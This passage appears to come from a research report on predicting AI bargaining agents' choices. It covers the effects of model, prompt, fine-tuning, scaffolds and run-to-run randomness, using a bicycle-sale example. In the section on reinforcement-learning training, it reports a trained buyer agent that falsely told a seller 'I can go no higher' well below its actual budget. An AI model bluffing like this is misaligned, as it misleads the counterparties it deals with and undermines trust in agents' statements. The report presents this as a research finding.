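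This arithmetic holds only if an instruction has the same effect on every model. Suppose instead that an instruction to be tough raises one model's price by $4 and lowers another's by $4, perhaps because the second model drives buyers away. The instruction's average effect is then zero, although it changes every price. Statisticians call this difference in effect an interaction and give it its own share. When the interaction is large, knowing both the model and the instructions improves a forecast by much more than the sum of their separate shares.

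### Shares measured on a creative task

Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, estimated all of these shares in an experiment on 12 models. They gave each model ten different prompts asking for uses for a plastic bottle and ran each prompt 100 times, for 12,000 responses in total. They counted the ideas in each response, a measure psychologists call fluency. An automated system rated each idea's originality from 1 to 5, and each response's originality score was the average of its ideas' ratings.

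They describe the score *Y* of a single response with the equation

Y = μ + α_m + β_p + (αβ)_mp + ε

Here μ is the overall average, α_m is the effect of the model, β_p is the effect of the prompt, (αβ)_mp is the interaction between the two, and ε is the variation between runs of the same model on the same prompt. The table shows how much of the variance comes from each.

| Source | Originality | Fluency |
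|---|---|---|
| Model | 41% | 51% |
| Prompt | 36% | 4% |
| Interaction of model and prompt | 12% | 11% |
| Repeated runs | 11% | 34% |

In the same 12,000 responses, the prompt affected originality almost as much as the model did, but it hardly affected the number of ideas. Haase and colleagues expected the second result, because none of the prompts asked for a particular number. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 listed more than 150 ideas on average, while Gemini 3 Pro listed about 14. An instruction to give exactly ten would presumably have removed most of that difference.

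A bargaining agent's instructions also leave many choices unspecified. The bicycle buyer's prompt might set a limit of $60 without specifying how low to start or how many counteroffers to make. If the pattern carries over, knowing the base model should help more with predicting these choices than with predicting the ones the prompt specifies.

The prompt's share for originality also depends on which prompts the researchers chose. Four of the ten prompts made only small changes to the basic one, such as synonyms or typos, and these had no significant effect on originality. The gains came from bigger changes, such as telling the model it was "the most creative person on the planet" or warning it against generic ideas. If the experiment had included only the small changes, the prompt's share would have been far below 36%.

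That creative persona affected some models much more than others. The variance between the models' originality scores was three times as large with the persona as with the basic prompt. Grok 4.1 ranked first with the persona but fell as low as 11th with other prompts, while Gemini 3 Pro came first or second with every prompt. A ranking based on one prompt would therefore have been a much better guide to Gemini 3 Pro's rank with other prompts than to Grok 4.1's.

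The next table converts these shares into forecasting errors. It shows how much of the typical error would remain if a forecaster knew the average score for the model, for the prompt, or for that combination of model and prompt. The error from always guessing the overall average counts as 100%.

| What the forecaster knows | Error left, originality | Error left, fluency |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 77% | 70% |
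| Prompt | 80% | 98% |
| Model and prompt | 32% | 58% |

Knowing only the model leaves more than two thirds of the error in both cases. For originality, also knowing the prompt removes more than half of the remaining error.

These percentages may not apply directly to bargaining. Listing uses for a bottle involves no opponent, whereas an agent's price depends on what the other side does. The prompts also contained nothing like a price limit, and such a limit can make some replies almost certain and rule out others. In a market where limits differ widely, the share due to instructions could be much larger than 36%.

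The share due to repeated runs could also be larger in a sale, which has only one final price. Responses in this experiment averaged almost 50 ideas, and taking the mean of their scores smooths out much of the randomness. Haase and colleagues also left each model on its provider's default settings, so their "model" share includes differences in temperature and other settings that a deployer may be able to change.

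### Why the studies seem to disagree

*Agentic Interactions* and the MIT competition both found that it matters who writes an agent's prompt. Anthropic acknowledges that Project Deal's result is somewhat in tension with the work of Imas and colleagues.

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what each study varied. The MIT competition used a single model, so the model could not account for any of the variance in results. Project Deal gave its agents two models of very different ability, but its test of instructions covered only whether a participant had asked for aggression.

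The studies also differed in who wrote the prompts. In the MIT competition and *Agentic Interactions*, people wrote the instructions themselves, so a skilled writer could gain an advantage over a careless one. In Project Deal, Claude interviewed everyone in the same way, and the answers went into prompts that Anthropic set up. That process probably reduced the effect of differences in writing skill. A marketplace that interviews its users might therefore have more predictable agents than one that lets them write their own prompts.

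Sample size also matters. An agent in Project Deal made fewer than six deals per market, while the MIT organisers needed 100 to 200 negotiations to identify the best prompt reliably. Project Deal's estimate for aggressive buyers was uncertain by almost $4 in either direction, so the study could easily have missed an effect as large as the $4 per deal associated with dominance in the MIT chair sale.

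Anthropic's conclusion is also compatible with price limits being important. Anthropic compared the model with bargaining style after accounting for the prices sellers had asked for, so style may matter less than the model while price limits matter more than either.

A bicycle seller who wants to use these results should therefore start from the effects in dollars, then work out the shares for the market at hand by estimating which models the buyers are likely to use and how widely their limits vary. The dollar effects may also depend on the price. Opus sellers' extra $2.68 was about 13% of the mean price in Project Deal. On a $75 bike, the advantage would still be $2.68 if it is a fixed amount, but about $10 if it grows in proportion to the price.

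## Experiments that retrain the model or add tools and planning steps

The bicycle seller can type a guessed price limit into a copy of the buyer's base model, but can't reproduce a deployer's private retraining. A deployer that fine-tunes an open model can truthfully name it as the base model even if the agent no longer bargains the way that model does.

### How training changes a bargainer

A deployer can fine-tune a bargaining agent by imitation, training it on negotiation transcripts to write what the negotiators wrote. In reinforcement learning, the model instead conducts negotiations itself, a formula scores each result, and training makes the moves that led to high scores more likely.

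Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a buyer this way. If the buyer has a budget *B*, the seller has a cost *C*, and they agree on a price *P*, the buyer's reward is

R = (B − P) / |B − C|

The buyer earns a reward of 1 for buying at the seller's cost and 0 for paying its whole budget or leaving without a deal. If it offers more than its budget or breaks the required format, the negotiation ends with a reward of −1. When the seller's cost is above the buyer's budget, every deal has a negative reward, so the buyer does best to walk away.

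The buyer negotiated over each product eight times, and the training algorithm compared each reward with the average of the eight. If seven attempts end at the full budget and earn 0, and one ends at a price that earns 0.8, the average is 0.1. Training then makes everything the buyer wrote in the successful attempt more likely, including a low first offer. The prompt included an instruction to get the lowest possible price but no advice to open at a fraction of the budget. The buyer learned to do so from the rewards over about 31,000 practice negotiations.

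### One cologne, two prices

Both sides started as Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct-2507, an open model by Alibaba. The seller kept its original weights, and the software stopped it from selling below cost. Liu and colleagues then tested the buyer on 128 products it had not seen in training. One was a cologne that cost the seller $23.24 and had a list price of $70. The buyer's budget was $56.

Before training, the buyer opened at $50. When the seller asked for $60, the buyer offered $56, called it "my max budget", and paid it. After training, the buyer opened at $10, raised its offer to $25 and then $30, and told the seller "I can go no higher." The seller accepted $30, although the buyer could have paid $26 more.

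A seller who had practiced against the public model would misread the trained buyer. The untrained buyer's opening offer was 89% of its budget, so the seller would take an opening offer of $10 to mean a budget of about $11. A seller with a cost of $23 would then see no reason to keep negotiating. The seller might also expect the buyer to be honest about its limit, but the trained version bluffs.

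The averages over all the test products changed in the same direction.

| Result against the original seller | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiations that end in a deal | 73% | 92% |
| Buyer's share of the surplus in completed deals | 24% | 84% |
| Buyer offers more than its budget | 10.4% | 0.1% |

The buyer also got better at walking away when no profitable deal was possible. Its average reward in those negotiations rose from −0.44 towards zero, the reward for walking away.

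The buyer's opening offers dropped quickly over the first 12 training steps. Between steps 12 and 20 they were so low that the deal rate fell to its lowest point, and the buyer then learned to open slightly higher. From step 30 it lowered its opening offers again but still closed about 90% of possible deals, which Liu and colleagues attribute to better persuasion. A forecaster who knew the base model and the reward formula would therefore still need to know when the training stopped.

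To test whether the new habits depended on the opponent used in training, the researchers gave the seller three hostile personas and also replaced it with GPT-5.4 set to high reasoning effort.

| Seller | Average reward before | Average reward after | Deals before | Deals after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.01 | 0.77 | 73% | 92% |
| Begging | −0.02 | 0.70 | 59% | 77% |
| Insulting | −0.16 | 0.50 | 35% | 73% |
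| Unyielding | −0.37 | 0.12 | 1% | 40% |
| GPT-5.4 | −0.27 | 0.41 | 61% | 75% |

Training helped against every seller, but the final reward varied widely. The reported reward of 0.41 against the GPT-5.4 seller may be too high. Liu and colleagues give the same figure for the average reward, which counts failed negotiations as zero, and for the buyer's share in completed deals. They can't both be right, because a quarter of the negotiations failed. If 0.41 is the share in completed deals, the average reward is about 0.31. That would still beat an untrained GPT-5.4 buyer, which earned at most 0.18 against the same seller.

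### When later training undoes earlier training

Retraining doesn't always move an agent far from its base model. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) retrained two smaller models from the same family, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B. They first had the models imitate negotiations that DeepSeek-R1 had played against itself, then used reinforcement learning, with the same algorithm as Liu and colleagues, in negotiations against GPT-4.1. The models learned to both buy and sell products from Craigslist and Amazon.

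The table shows results against GPT-4.1 in cases where a profitable deal was possible. Each cell gives the agent's share of the surplus in completed deals, followed by its deal rate.

| Agent | Released model | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B buyer | 22%, 70% | 41%, 86% | 20%, 70% |
| 8B seller | 33%, 80% | 61%, 70% | 32%, 78% |
| 14B buyer | 23%, 97% | 45%, 72% | 22%, 96% |
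| 14B seller | 39%, 97% | 58%, 49% | 40%, 99% |

Imitation made all four agents claim more in the deals they completed. The gains were larger against o3-mini, which played no part in the training, at between 24 and 40 percentage points. In the fifth of cases with the lowest budgets, the 8B buyer's share against o3-mini rose from 2% to 32%.

However, three of the four agents also lost deals. The 14B seller failed to sell in half of its negotiations with GPT-4.1, so its average share fell from about 38% to 29% with failures counted as zero. By the same measure, the other three agents came out ahead.

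Reinforcement learning then removed almost all of these gains. It also undid the 8B seller's improvement in obeying its limit. When no profitable deal existed, the released model still agreed to a deal in 4% of negotiations with GPT-4.1. Imitation training cut this rate to 0.5%, and reinforcement learning returned it to 4%. Against o3-mini, the rate ended at 6.5%, higher than the released model's.

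Bergemann and colleagues blame the reward. An agent got no points for its share of the surplus whether it walked away or accepted a loss, so it had little reason to avoid bad deals and some reason to close every deal. This explanation fits the 14B seller, whose average share rose from 29% to 40%, counting failures as zero. It fits the 8B buyer poorly, because that agent closed fewer deals after reinforcement learning and its average share fell from 35% to 14%. Other parts of the reward may explain the buyer's result, since up to 1.5 of the 2.5 available points were for valid tool calls and consistent offers rather than for a good price.

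A forecaster who rehearsed with the public Qwen3-14B would have predicted the finished agent's average results well, but not those of the same agent halfway through training, where the forecast would have been badly wrong. In Liu and colleagues' study, however, the public model predicted the finished agent poorly. If the other side learns that a deployer has retrained a model, it therefore has reason to trust a copy of the public model less, but it still doesn't know how the agent's behavior has changed.

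### Retraining compared with switching models

Liu and colleagues gave 15 untrained buyers the same test as their trained one, counting a model with reasoning on and off as two buyers. In completed deals, the untrained buyers' shares of the surplus ranged from 5% to 44%. Training raised one model's share from 24% to 84%, a 60-point gain that exceeds the 39-point range among the untrained buyers.

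The imitation stage in Bergemann and colleagues' study had a smaller but still large effect, raising the 14B buyer's share of the surplus from 23% to 45%. They also had five leading models buy the same products from GPT-4.1, and these took between 27% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) and 56% (OpenAI's o3). The 14B buyer therefore started below all five and ended ahead of three. The five-model comparison appears to be the 15,000-negotiation Yale comparison that Newsroom America announced without naming the models. o3 won it both as a buyer and as a seller.

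So retraining can matter at least as much as the choice of base model, but both teams trained their agents specifically to bargain. Fine-tuning an agent to sound like a company's customer service might change the agent's prices far less, and neither experiment tested this.

### Adding a memory and a plan

A scaffold can alter an agent's behavior without changing the model's weights. *PieArena*, a benchmark built on exercises from MBA negotiation courses, tests this with 13 models. Each model negotiated once as released and once with two added modules. The first module tracks the negotiation and infers what the other side wants, and the second sets goals and tactics for each round.

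One exercise has a recruiter and a consultant agree on a start date, division, city, salary, signing bonus and housing allowance. They value these terms differently, so both can gain by trading one for another. For example, the consultant prefers a dollar of signing bonus to a dollar of salary, up to a limit. Each model played both sides 20 times in each setup. The table shows the joint gain as a percentage of the maximum possible. Pairs of business students averaged 87%.

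| Model | Plain | With both modules |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 96% | 97% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 95% | 95% |
| Grok 3 | 85% | 96% |
| GPT-4.1 | 81% | 90% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 80% | 90% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75% | 86% |

Across all 13 models, the average rose from 86% to 92%, and the gap between the best and worst models shrank from 21 points to 11. Knowing the model therefore helps less in predicting the joint gain when every agent has the modules. Not knowing whether an agent has them can add considerable uncertainty. Grok 3 gained 11 points with them, about half the original gap between the best and worst models.

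Weaker models gained more partly because they had more room to improve. GPT-5 was already at 96%, so no scaffold could have added more than four points. The researchers also suggest that the modules add the ability to reason about several issues together, which strong models already have. However, a model can lack this ability and still be a strong competitor. Claude Opus 4.5 gained ten points here, although it was among the top four in head-to-head negotiations over several issues.

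The modules mattered less for GPT-5 when it haggled over price alone. In another exercise, it bought a property from business students and took 60% of the surplus on average. Its share was somewhat larger with the modules than without them, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

### PieArena's ranking of models

For its ranking, *PieArena* has different models negotiate against each other and estimates a skill score for each one. If one model's score is higher than its opponent's by *d*, its expected share of the surplus is

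1 / (1 + e^(−d))

before adjustments for role and for who speaks first. In the price-only exercise, GPT-5 scored 0.46 higher than Gemini 2.5 Flash, which implies a share of 61%. When both had the modules, the difference was 0.23 and the implied share 56%.

The table gives the models' ranks in the exercises with several issues and in the one with only a price. A range such as 1–4 means the model ranked somewhere within it.

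| Model | Several issues, plain | Several issues, modules | Price only, plain | Price only, modules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1–4 | 1–4 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1–4 | 1–4 | 9–13 | 8–13 |
| Grok 3 | 1–4 | 1–4 | 9–13 | 8–13 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1–4 | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5 | 11 | 6 | 4 |
| Grok 4 | 6 | 1–4 | 5 | 3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 7 | 5 | 7 | 5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 8 | 10 | 3 | 7 |
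| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9 | 12 | 9–13 | 8–13 |
| GPT-4.1 | 10 | 9 | 4 | 8–13 |
| Grok 3 mini | 11 | 8 | 9–13 | 8–13 |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 12 | 7 | 9–13 | 8–13 |
| o4-mini-high | 13 | 13 | 8 | 6 |

GPT-5 did well in every column, so a forecaster could have predicted that it would beat most rivals. Some other comparisons depend on the setup. In negotiations over several issues, a plain ERNIE 4.5 agent's expected share of the surplus against a plain Gemini 2.5 Flash agent is about 46%, but it rises to about 52% if both agents have the modules. Many neighbouring models have overlapping margins of error, so a change of one or two places in the ranking may not reflect a real difference.

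The ranking uses matches in which either both agents have the added modules or neither does. It therefore doesn't show how much more a buyer would win by adding the modules when the seller's agent lacks them.

Although the modules can help a model find better trades, they also made some models worse at calculating what those trades are worth. In negotiations over several issues, Claude Sonnet 4.5's calculations were accurate 80% of the time without the modules and 57% with them. Grok 3 mini's accuracy fell from 81% to 63%, while GPT-5.2 made no errors in either setup. The researchers suspect that the modules' extra text overloads weaker models.

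### Private reasoning and programs that set the price

Private reasoning is a simpler way to add planning, and Liu and colleagues tested five untrained models both with and without it.

| Model | Share without reasoning | Share with reasoning | Deals without reasoning | Deals with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 43% | 44% | 84% | 92% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 33% | 33% | 86% | 92% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 40% | 35% | 78% | 78% |
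| gpt-oss-20b | 13% | 17% | 58% | 67% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 5% | 9% | 53% | 67% |

Reasoning raised the deal rate of four models by 6 to 14 points but never changed the buyer's share in completed deals by more than about 5 points. This agrees with Liang and Xu's finding that more reasoning effort made little difference to how GPT-5.2 divided the gain. A seller who doesn't know whether reasoning is on could still forecast the price fairly well, but would be less sure of reaching a deal. The weakest model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, also offered more than its budget in 25% of negotiations without reasoning and in 6% with it.

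In other scaffolds, the model does not choose the price. Liu and colleagues describe an earlier system in which a separate program calculates the offers and the language model provides the conversation around them. FishBargain, the agent that haggles for sellers on Xianyu, also has separate components for reading prices, planning and writing replies, according to Bergemann and colleagues. If the bicycle buyer's agent worked like the earlier system, the seller could use a copy of its base model to learn how the agent talks, but would have to work out the program's pricing rule from the offers.

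## Repeated runs of the same agent

Suppose the bicycle seller knew everything about the buyer's agent, including its base model, price limit, exact prompt, tools and settings. The seller could work out how likely each reply was but couldn't be sure of the next one, because the same agent can respond differently to the same message.

### How a model draws its next token

Before writing each token, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score. The software then turns the scores into probabilities with a formula called softmax:

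p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the score of token *i*, and T is the temperature. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) applies the formula to an invented customer-support agent with four possible next steps, treating each step as a single token.

| Next step | Score | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | 2.5 | 87% | 64% | 45% |
| Escalate the case | 1.35 | 9% | 20% | 25% |
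| Ask a question | 1.0 | 4% | 14% | 21% |
| Deny the request | −1.0 | 0.1% | 2% | 8% |

A higher temperature makes the software pick low-scoring tokens more often, but it doesn't change the scores or their ranking. At a temperature of zero, the formula would divide by zero, so the software normally takes the token with the highest score. Some deployers also exclude unlikely tokens before the draw. If the support agent could choose only between its top two options at T = 1, the chance of looking up the order would rise from 64% to 76%.

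The draw comes from a pseudo-random number generator, an algorithm that produces the same sequence of numbers whenever it starts from the same value, called the seed. Hydari and Iqbal show that two copies of a model with the same seed, text and software write identical replies if the arithmetic is also identical. The bicycle seller would therefore need the buyer's seed as well as its prompt. Even these might not be enough if the buyer looks up the prices of similar bikes, because the listings could change between the rehearsal and the real negotiation.

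### Why replies can differ at temperature zero

A temperature of zero removes the random draw, but the scores themselves can vary slightly. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) traces this to the way computers round numbers, because with rounding, a sum can depend on the order of addition. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,230 gives 1,234, which rounds back to 1,230, so adding 4 twice changes nothing. If the computer adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and adding that to 1,230 gives 1,238, which rounds to 1,240.

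A provider's server processes requests from many users in batches. The batch size affects how the server divides up the additions, and therefore their order. As a result, the buyer's agent can get slightly different scores for the same input at busy and quiet times. If two tokens are nearly tied, this can change which one scores higher, and the rest of the reply then continues from a different token.

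Thinking Machines Lab sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen3 model 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 different texts, and the most common appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". The lab then rewrote the calculations so that their order no longer depended on the batch, and all 1,000 texts came out the same. In a speed test on a smaller model, this fix increased the time for a batch of work from 26 seconds to 42.

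A newer method reduces that overhead. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes LLM-42, a project that checks the output and redoes parts of it where necessary, but only for requests that need an exact repeat. The paper concludes that exact reproducibility is a solvable engineering problem rather than a fundamental limit. However, a seller can't make the buyer's provider use either method.

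These numerical differences seem to affect few tokens directly. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) reports that outputs diverged at only a small number of positions across thousands of fixed-seed requests to OpenAI's API. It also notes that identical open models have performed differently on different providers' systems, so a seller should preferably rehearse with the buyer's provider. Rounding also shifts the probabilities at higher temperatures, according to *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026), though the random draw presumably matters much more there.

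The 80 texts about Feynman are weak evidence of how often a bargaining agent would change its decision at temperature zero, because an agent can word the same decision in many ways.

### From one reply to a whole negotiation

Small differences can build up over a conversation. Suppose each simulated turn has a 90% chance of making the same offer or decision as the real one, independently of the other turns. The chance that all six turns of a conversation match is then 0.9⁶, or about 53%. For a 90% chance of matching all six, each turn would have to match more than 98% of the time. Shorter negotiations are easier to match in full, and those in Liang and Xu's experiment lasted about three rounds on average. With three turns, the chance of a complete match is 73%.

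The seller can avoid most of this accumulation during a real negotiation by restarting the simulation from the actual conversation after every reply. Each forecast then covers only the next turn and is right 90% of the time. This method doesn't help a seller who wants to predict the whole negotiation in advance.

The final price is often easier to predict than the offers that lead to it, because many different sequences of offers end at similar prices. Suppose a buyer's agent with the $100 limit opens at $45 and raises its offer six times, each time by either $2 or $4 with equal probability. The chance of predicting all six raises is 1 in 64, or less than 2%. But the small and large raises tend to balance out, so a forecast of $63 for the last offer has a 78% chance of being within $2.

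The opening offer also helps with prediction. *LLM Agents for Bargaining with Utility-based Feedback* (2025) reports that the first offer explains most of the variance in the final deal when two language models bargain over a price. In a real negotiation, the seller knows this offer early and may have made it.

Differences between runs don't always average out, because a single sentence can decide a negotiation. In *Faithful Delegates?*, Dylan Zongmin Liu (2026) tested agents against a scripted opponent that offers exactly the agent's limit once it learns what the limit is. A simple rule-based agent won 70% of the available surplus, but it won nothing when it used the same strategy and also stated its limit. The 17 language models tested revealed their limits in 2% to 80% of negotiations, depending on the model. An agent that revealed its limit in half its runs would get good prices in some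 and poor ones in others, and its average price would describe neither group. The effect would usually be smaller against today's language models, which often fail to exploit a limit they have learned.

### How much real agents vary

The most extensive measurements of run-to-run variation come from reasoning tasks. *ReasonBENCH* (Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 models using the same simple prompts, and separately compared ten methods of organising a model's reasoning, all on GPT-4.1 Nano. Each model and method was run 30 times on six tasks, including arithmetic puzzles, programming and writing sonnets. On questions that require combining several facts, o4-mini scored higher than Claude Haiku 4.5 in 88% of paired runs. The best method beat its nearest competitor in only 77% of paired runs. A forecaster who knew which model or method was better on average would still be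 wrong about some individual comparisons.

Scores on individual questions varied much more between runs than average scores did. Potatmitis and colleagues attributed only 0.6% of the variance in the models' scores to differences between whole runs. Another 26.7% remained after they had accounted for the task, the model, the question, how each model did on each question and the length of the output. They describe this remainder as unexplained, but most of it is probably variation from run to run, since the same model was answering the same question. If so, someone who predicted scores from each model's average on each question would still have a typical error about half as large as that of someone who used only the overall average.

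Scores in *ReasonBENCH* varied from run to run about as much at a temperature of zero as at 0.7, and sometimes more. Greater reasoning effort and clearer prompts didn't reduce the variation either. Some of the methods search through several possible solutions, so small differences have many chances to change the result.

In negotiation studies, averages are also steady while single results vary. *AgenticPay*, the benchmark introduced in *From Chats to Markets* (2026), has 160 negotiations over goods, taxi rides, food and apartments. Its main score, which has a maximum of 100, is higher for quick deals that create a large gain and divide it evenly. Five models played both sides of every negotiation three times. The last column of the table is this report's rough estimate of the typical variation in a single negotiation's score. It assumes that chance affects each of the 160 negotiations independently,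 which makes this variation √160, or about 12.6, times the variation in the average.

| Model | Average score | Variation in the average | Implied variation in one negotiation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 42.1 | ±0.9 | ±11 |
| GPT-5.4 | 35.4 | ±1.2 | ±15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 34.9 | ±1.0 | ±13 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 24.8 | ±1.7 | ±22 |
| InternVL3-38B | 23.1 | ±2.0 | ±25 |

Three repeats are too few for a precise estimate, but a model whose average score moves by only a point could easily score 15 points higher or lower when it repeats a single negotiation. Changing the temperature also barely affected the average. On a subset of 32 negotiations, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 42.4 at a temperature of zero, 42.6 at 0.7 and 41.9 at 1.0.

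Averages in auctions can be even steadier. In *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (2025), GPT-4o bid in 15 successive rounds of a sealed-bid auction. On a scaled measure, its bids differed from the optimal ones by an average of 0.2523 in the first five rounds and 0.2524 in the last five. Someone who had seen the early rounds could have predicted the later average, but not any particular bid.

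When an agent repeats a task, the kinds of steps it takes vary less than their details. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) gave six models 19 office tasks, such as finding an email and scheduling a meeting with its sender, and ran each task ten times at a temperature of 1.0. The order in which the agents used their tools scored 0.87 for similarity between runs, where 1 means identical, and the details they entered scored 0.69. Their final messages matched word for word less than 5% of the time. By analogy, a seller might be able to predict that a buyer's agent will make a counteroffer without knowing whether it will offer $58 or $62. Most differences in detail were harmless in the office tasks, but in a negotiation the number often matters most.

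Clear instructions make an agent's behavior more repeatable. The details that Yagubyan's agents entered had a similarity score of 0.72 on well-specified tasks and 0.52 on vague ones, such as "Help me prepare for my meetings tomorrow". A buyer's agent told to "get me a good deal on a bike" would therefore probably vary more than one given a price limit and a target.

The amount of variation also depends on the model. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) had four models look up the answers to 200 questions, running each model ten times per question at a temperature of 0.7. In ten runs on the same question, Claude Sonnet 4.5 took an average of 2.3 different sequences of actions, GPT-5 took 2.4, Gemini 3 Pro took 3.2 and Llama 3.1 70B took 4.2. Llama's runs first diverged at the second step on about half the questions, compared with 4% to 6% for Claude and GPT-5. Knowing the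 base model therefore helps a forecaster judge how confident to be, as well as what to predict.

Deployers can also change how much an agent varies between runs. *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (2026) fine-tuned models with a reward for behaving consistently when the preceding interaction was the same, which significantly reduced this variation. An agent trained this way would be easier to predict from its own past behavior, but someone who tested only the public version of its base model would underestimate how predictable it is.

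Long tasks leave the most room for runs to diverge. In *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), models ran a simulated vending machine business, with more than 20 million tokens per run. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs that went badly wrong. Those models are now old. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the successor benchmark covers a full simulated year and includes negotiations with suppliers, some of them adversarial, and its headline score is still an average of five runs.

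### Agents that randomise on purpose

Even with sampling, a model that gives one answer a probability close to 100% will produce it in nearly every run. Artificial Wasteland's *The Same Dice*, a small pre-registered experiment from November 2026, illustrates this with 320 instances of one Claude model, split into groups of forty. Each instance picked a whole number from 1 to 100 and couldn't communicate with the others. The instructions differed between groups.

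| Instructions | Most common answers | Different numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Just answer | 37 (all 40) | 1 |
| Match most of the others | 42 (37 times), 50 (3 times) | 2 |
| Choose a number few others will give | 60 (18 times), 76 (5 times) | 14 |
| The same, with a private token | No number more than twice | 32 |
| The same, with permission to use tools | No number more than 4 times | 33 |

The forty instances that had to avoid picking the same number without any private information produced far fewer different numbers than forty rolls of a hundred-sided die, which would give about 33 on average. Many of them calculated a number from a session identifier, but all forty saw the same identifier, and 18 arrived at 60. Giving each instance a different private token solved this problem.

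The experiment tested one model on one night, the choices were trivial, and the website that published it is the work of Claude instances. It is still a useful illustration for a forecaster. A single copy would have predicted all forty answers in the first group, but if the forecaster had left out the instruction to match the others, the copy would have answered 37 when most of the real instances answered 42. A copy would have been almost useless for predicting the exact number chosen by an instance with a private token.

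A deployer who wants to be hard to predict could use the same method, just as a random password protects the business partner in the theoretical example. The bicycle buyer's software could randomly choose a whole-dollar opening offer from $40 to $50. A seller who knew the model, the prompt and this rule would still have only a 1 in 11 chance of guessing it.

### What a seller can learn from many simulations

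Hydari and Iqbal advise measuring an agent's behavior as a distribution over many runs if it is expected to vary. Suppose that, as in the earlier example, many simulations of the $70 proposal give a 41% chance of acceptance, a 50% chance of a counteroffer and a 9% chance of walking away. If the real buyer's choice is another independent run with the same probabilities, a single simulation will match it about 43% of the time (0.41² + 0.50² + 0.09²). Always predicting a counteroffer would be right 50% of the time.

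The same probabilities are much more useful to a dealer who makes the proposal to 1,000 similar agents. About 410 will accept, and the number will usually be between 380 and 440. That is precise enough to plan stock or compare prices of $70 and $75, even though the dealer can't predict which agents will accept.

Mehta gives a formula for how many runs such an estimate needs. With a probability of at least 95%, the share of *k* independent runs that give a particular answer is within

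√(ln 40 / 2k)

of that answer's true probability. This allows an error of 43 percentage points with ten runs and 30 points with 20. By the same formula, 100 runs reduce it to 14 points and 1,000 runs to about 4. The formula covers the worst case, and an estimate of around 41% from 100 runs would usually be within 10 points of the true figure.

More runs reduce only the error that comes from chance. If the seller gives its copy of the buyer a limit of $100 when the real buyer's limit is $60, a thousand simulations will produce a precise estimate of how a buyer with a $100 limit would behave.

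## Direct tests of predicting a model's choices

Most research on AI negotiators compares average results. A few studies forecast individual choices and score the forecasts, which is closer to what the bicycle seller needs. Other studies test whether knowing more about an opponent leads to a better result.

### Predicting decisions from other answers

If a buyer's agent has said that a bicycle is probably stolen, the seller can guess how it will answer several other questions about that bicycle. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested how accurate such guesses can be. They gave nine language models 500 cases in each of three domains. In the first, the model read a patient's profile and judged whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. In the second, it read a transcript of Werewolf, a party game with secret roles, and judged whether a particular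 player was a werewolf. In the third, it read a description of a social science experiment and judged which of two conditions would produce the higher average result.

Each model answered 16 questions about every case. Three asked how likely the event was, and 13 asked for a decision, such as whether to screen the patient or accept a bet on the diagnosis. Smolin and Wilder tried to account for all 16 answers with one number per case, *z*, which they interpret as the model's degree of belief. For a yes-or-no decision, their formula is

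ln(p / (1 − p)) = α + β × ln(z / (1 − z))

where *p* is the probability that the model says yes, and α and β describe how it treats that particular question. With invented values of 2.08 for α and 3 for β, a model with a belief of 20% says yes 11% of the time. At a belief of 33% it says yes half the time, and at 50% it does so 89% of the time.

Smolin and Wilder estimated α and β from one set of cases. For new cases, they inferred *z* from the 13 decisions and used it to predict the three likelihood answers, and then did the reverse. For highly capable models, the predictions explained 60% to 90% of the variance in the answers, so the typical error was between a third and two thirds of the error from always guessing each question's average answer. Predictions for less capable models were much less accurate.

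For the most capable models, a formula fitted to two domains also explained roughly 60% to 80% of the variance in decisions in the third. A single question asking the best models for a numerical probability gave over 90% of the predictive performance of using all their other answers. Weaker models were more sensitive to how a question was framed, and often needed a stronger belief to accept a bet than to make an equivalent decision in another form.

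Two runs of the same model can reach different beliefs about the same case. Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 write several separate lines of reasoning about each case, then sampled several probabilities after each one. About half of the variance in the probabilities for a case came from which reasoning the model had written. Answers sampled after one line of reasoning usually helped to predict answers sampled after another, but less well than answers sampled after the same reasoning did. This limits how well the bicycle seller can predict the buyer's agent, because the seller's copy of the model will write its own reasoning without access to the agent's.

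The forecaster in this study had advantages that the seller lacks. It had access to every prompt and to many answers about the same case, and the model had no opponent.

### Predicting every move in rock-paper-scissors

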